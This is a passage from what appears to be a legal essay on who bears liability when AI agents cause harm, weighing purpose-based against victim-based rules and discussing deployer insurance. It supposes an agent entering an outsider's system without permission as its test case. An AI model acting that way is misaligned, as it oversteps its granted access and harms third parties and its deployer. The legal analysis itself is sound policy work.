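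A rule based on an agent's purpose would be hard to apply because one agent can move between settings in an afternoon. A general assistant might book a flight, answer a patient's question and change a company's payroll, and the parties would argue about which purpose it was serving. Rules based on the victim and the type of harm are easier to apply, because a court knows both by the time somebody sues. If an agent enters an outsider's system without permission, the law could require the deployer to compensate the outsider first, without proof of fault. It could also keep the suppliers jointly liable for their own carelessness and let the companies divide the loss by fault.

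Such a rule would work only if the deployer could pay. Abraham and Sharkey consider whether insurance is available when deciding how much liability is reasonable. A travel company that could buy $10 million of cover at an affordable price could safely pay first. If no insurer would offer that cover, the rule might bankrupt the travel company and leave the reservation company to pursue the vendor for the unpaid balance.
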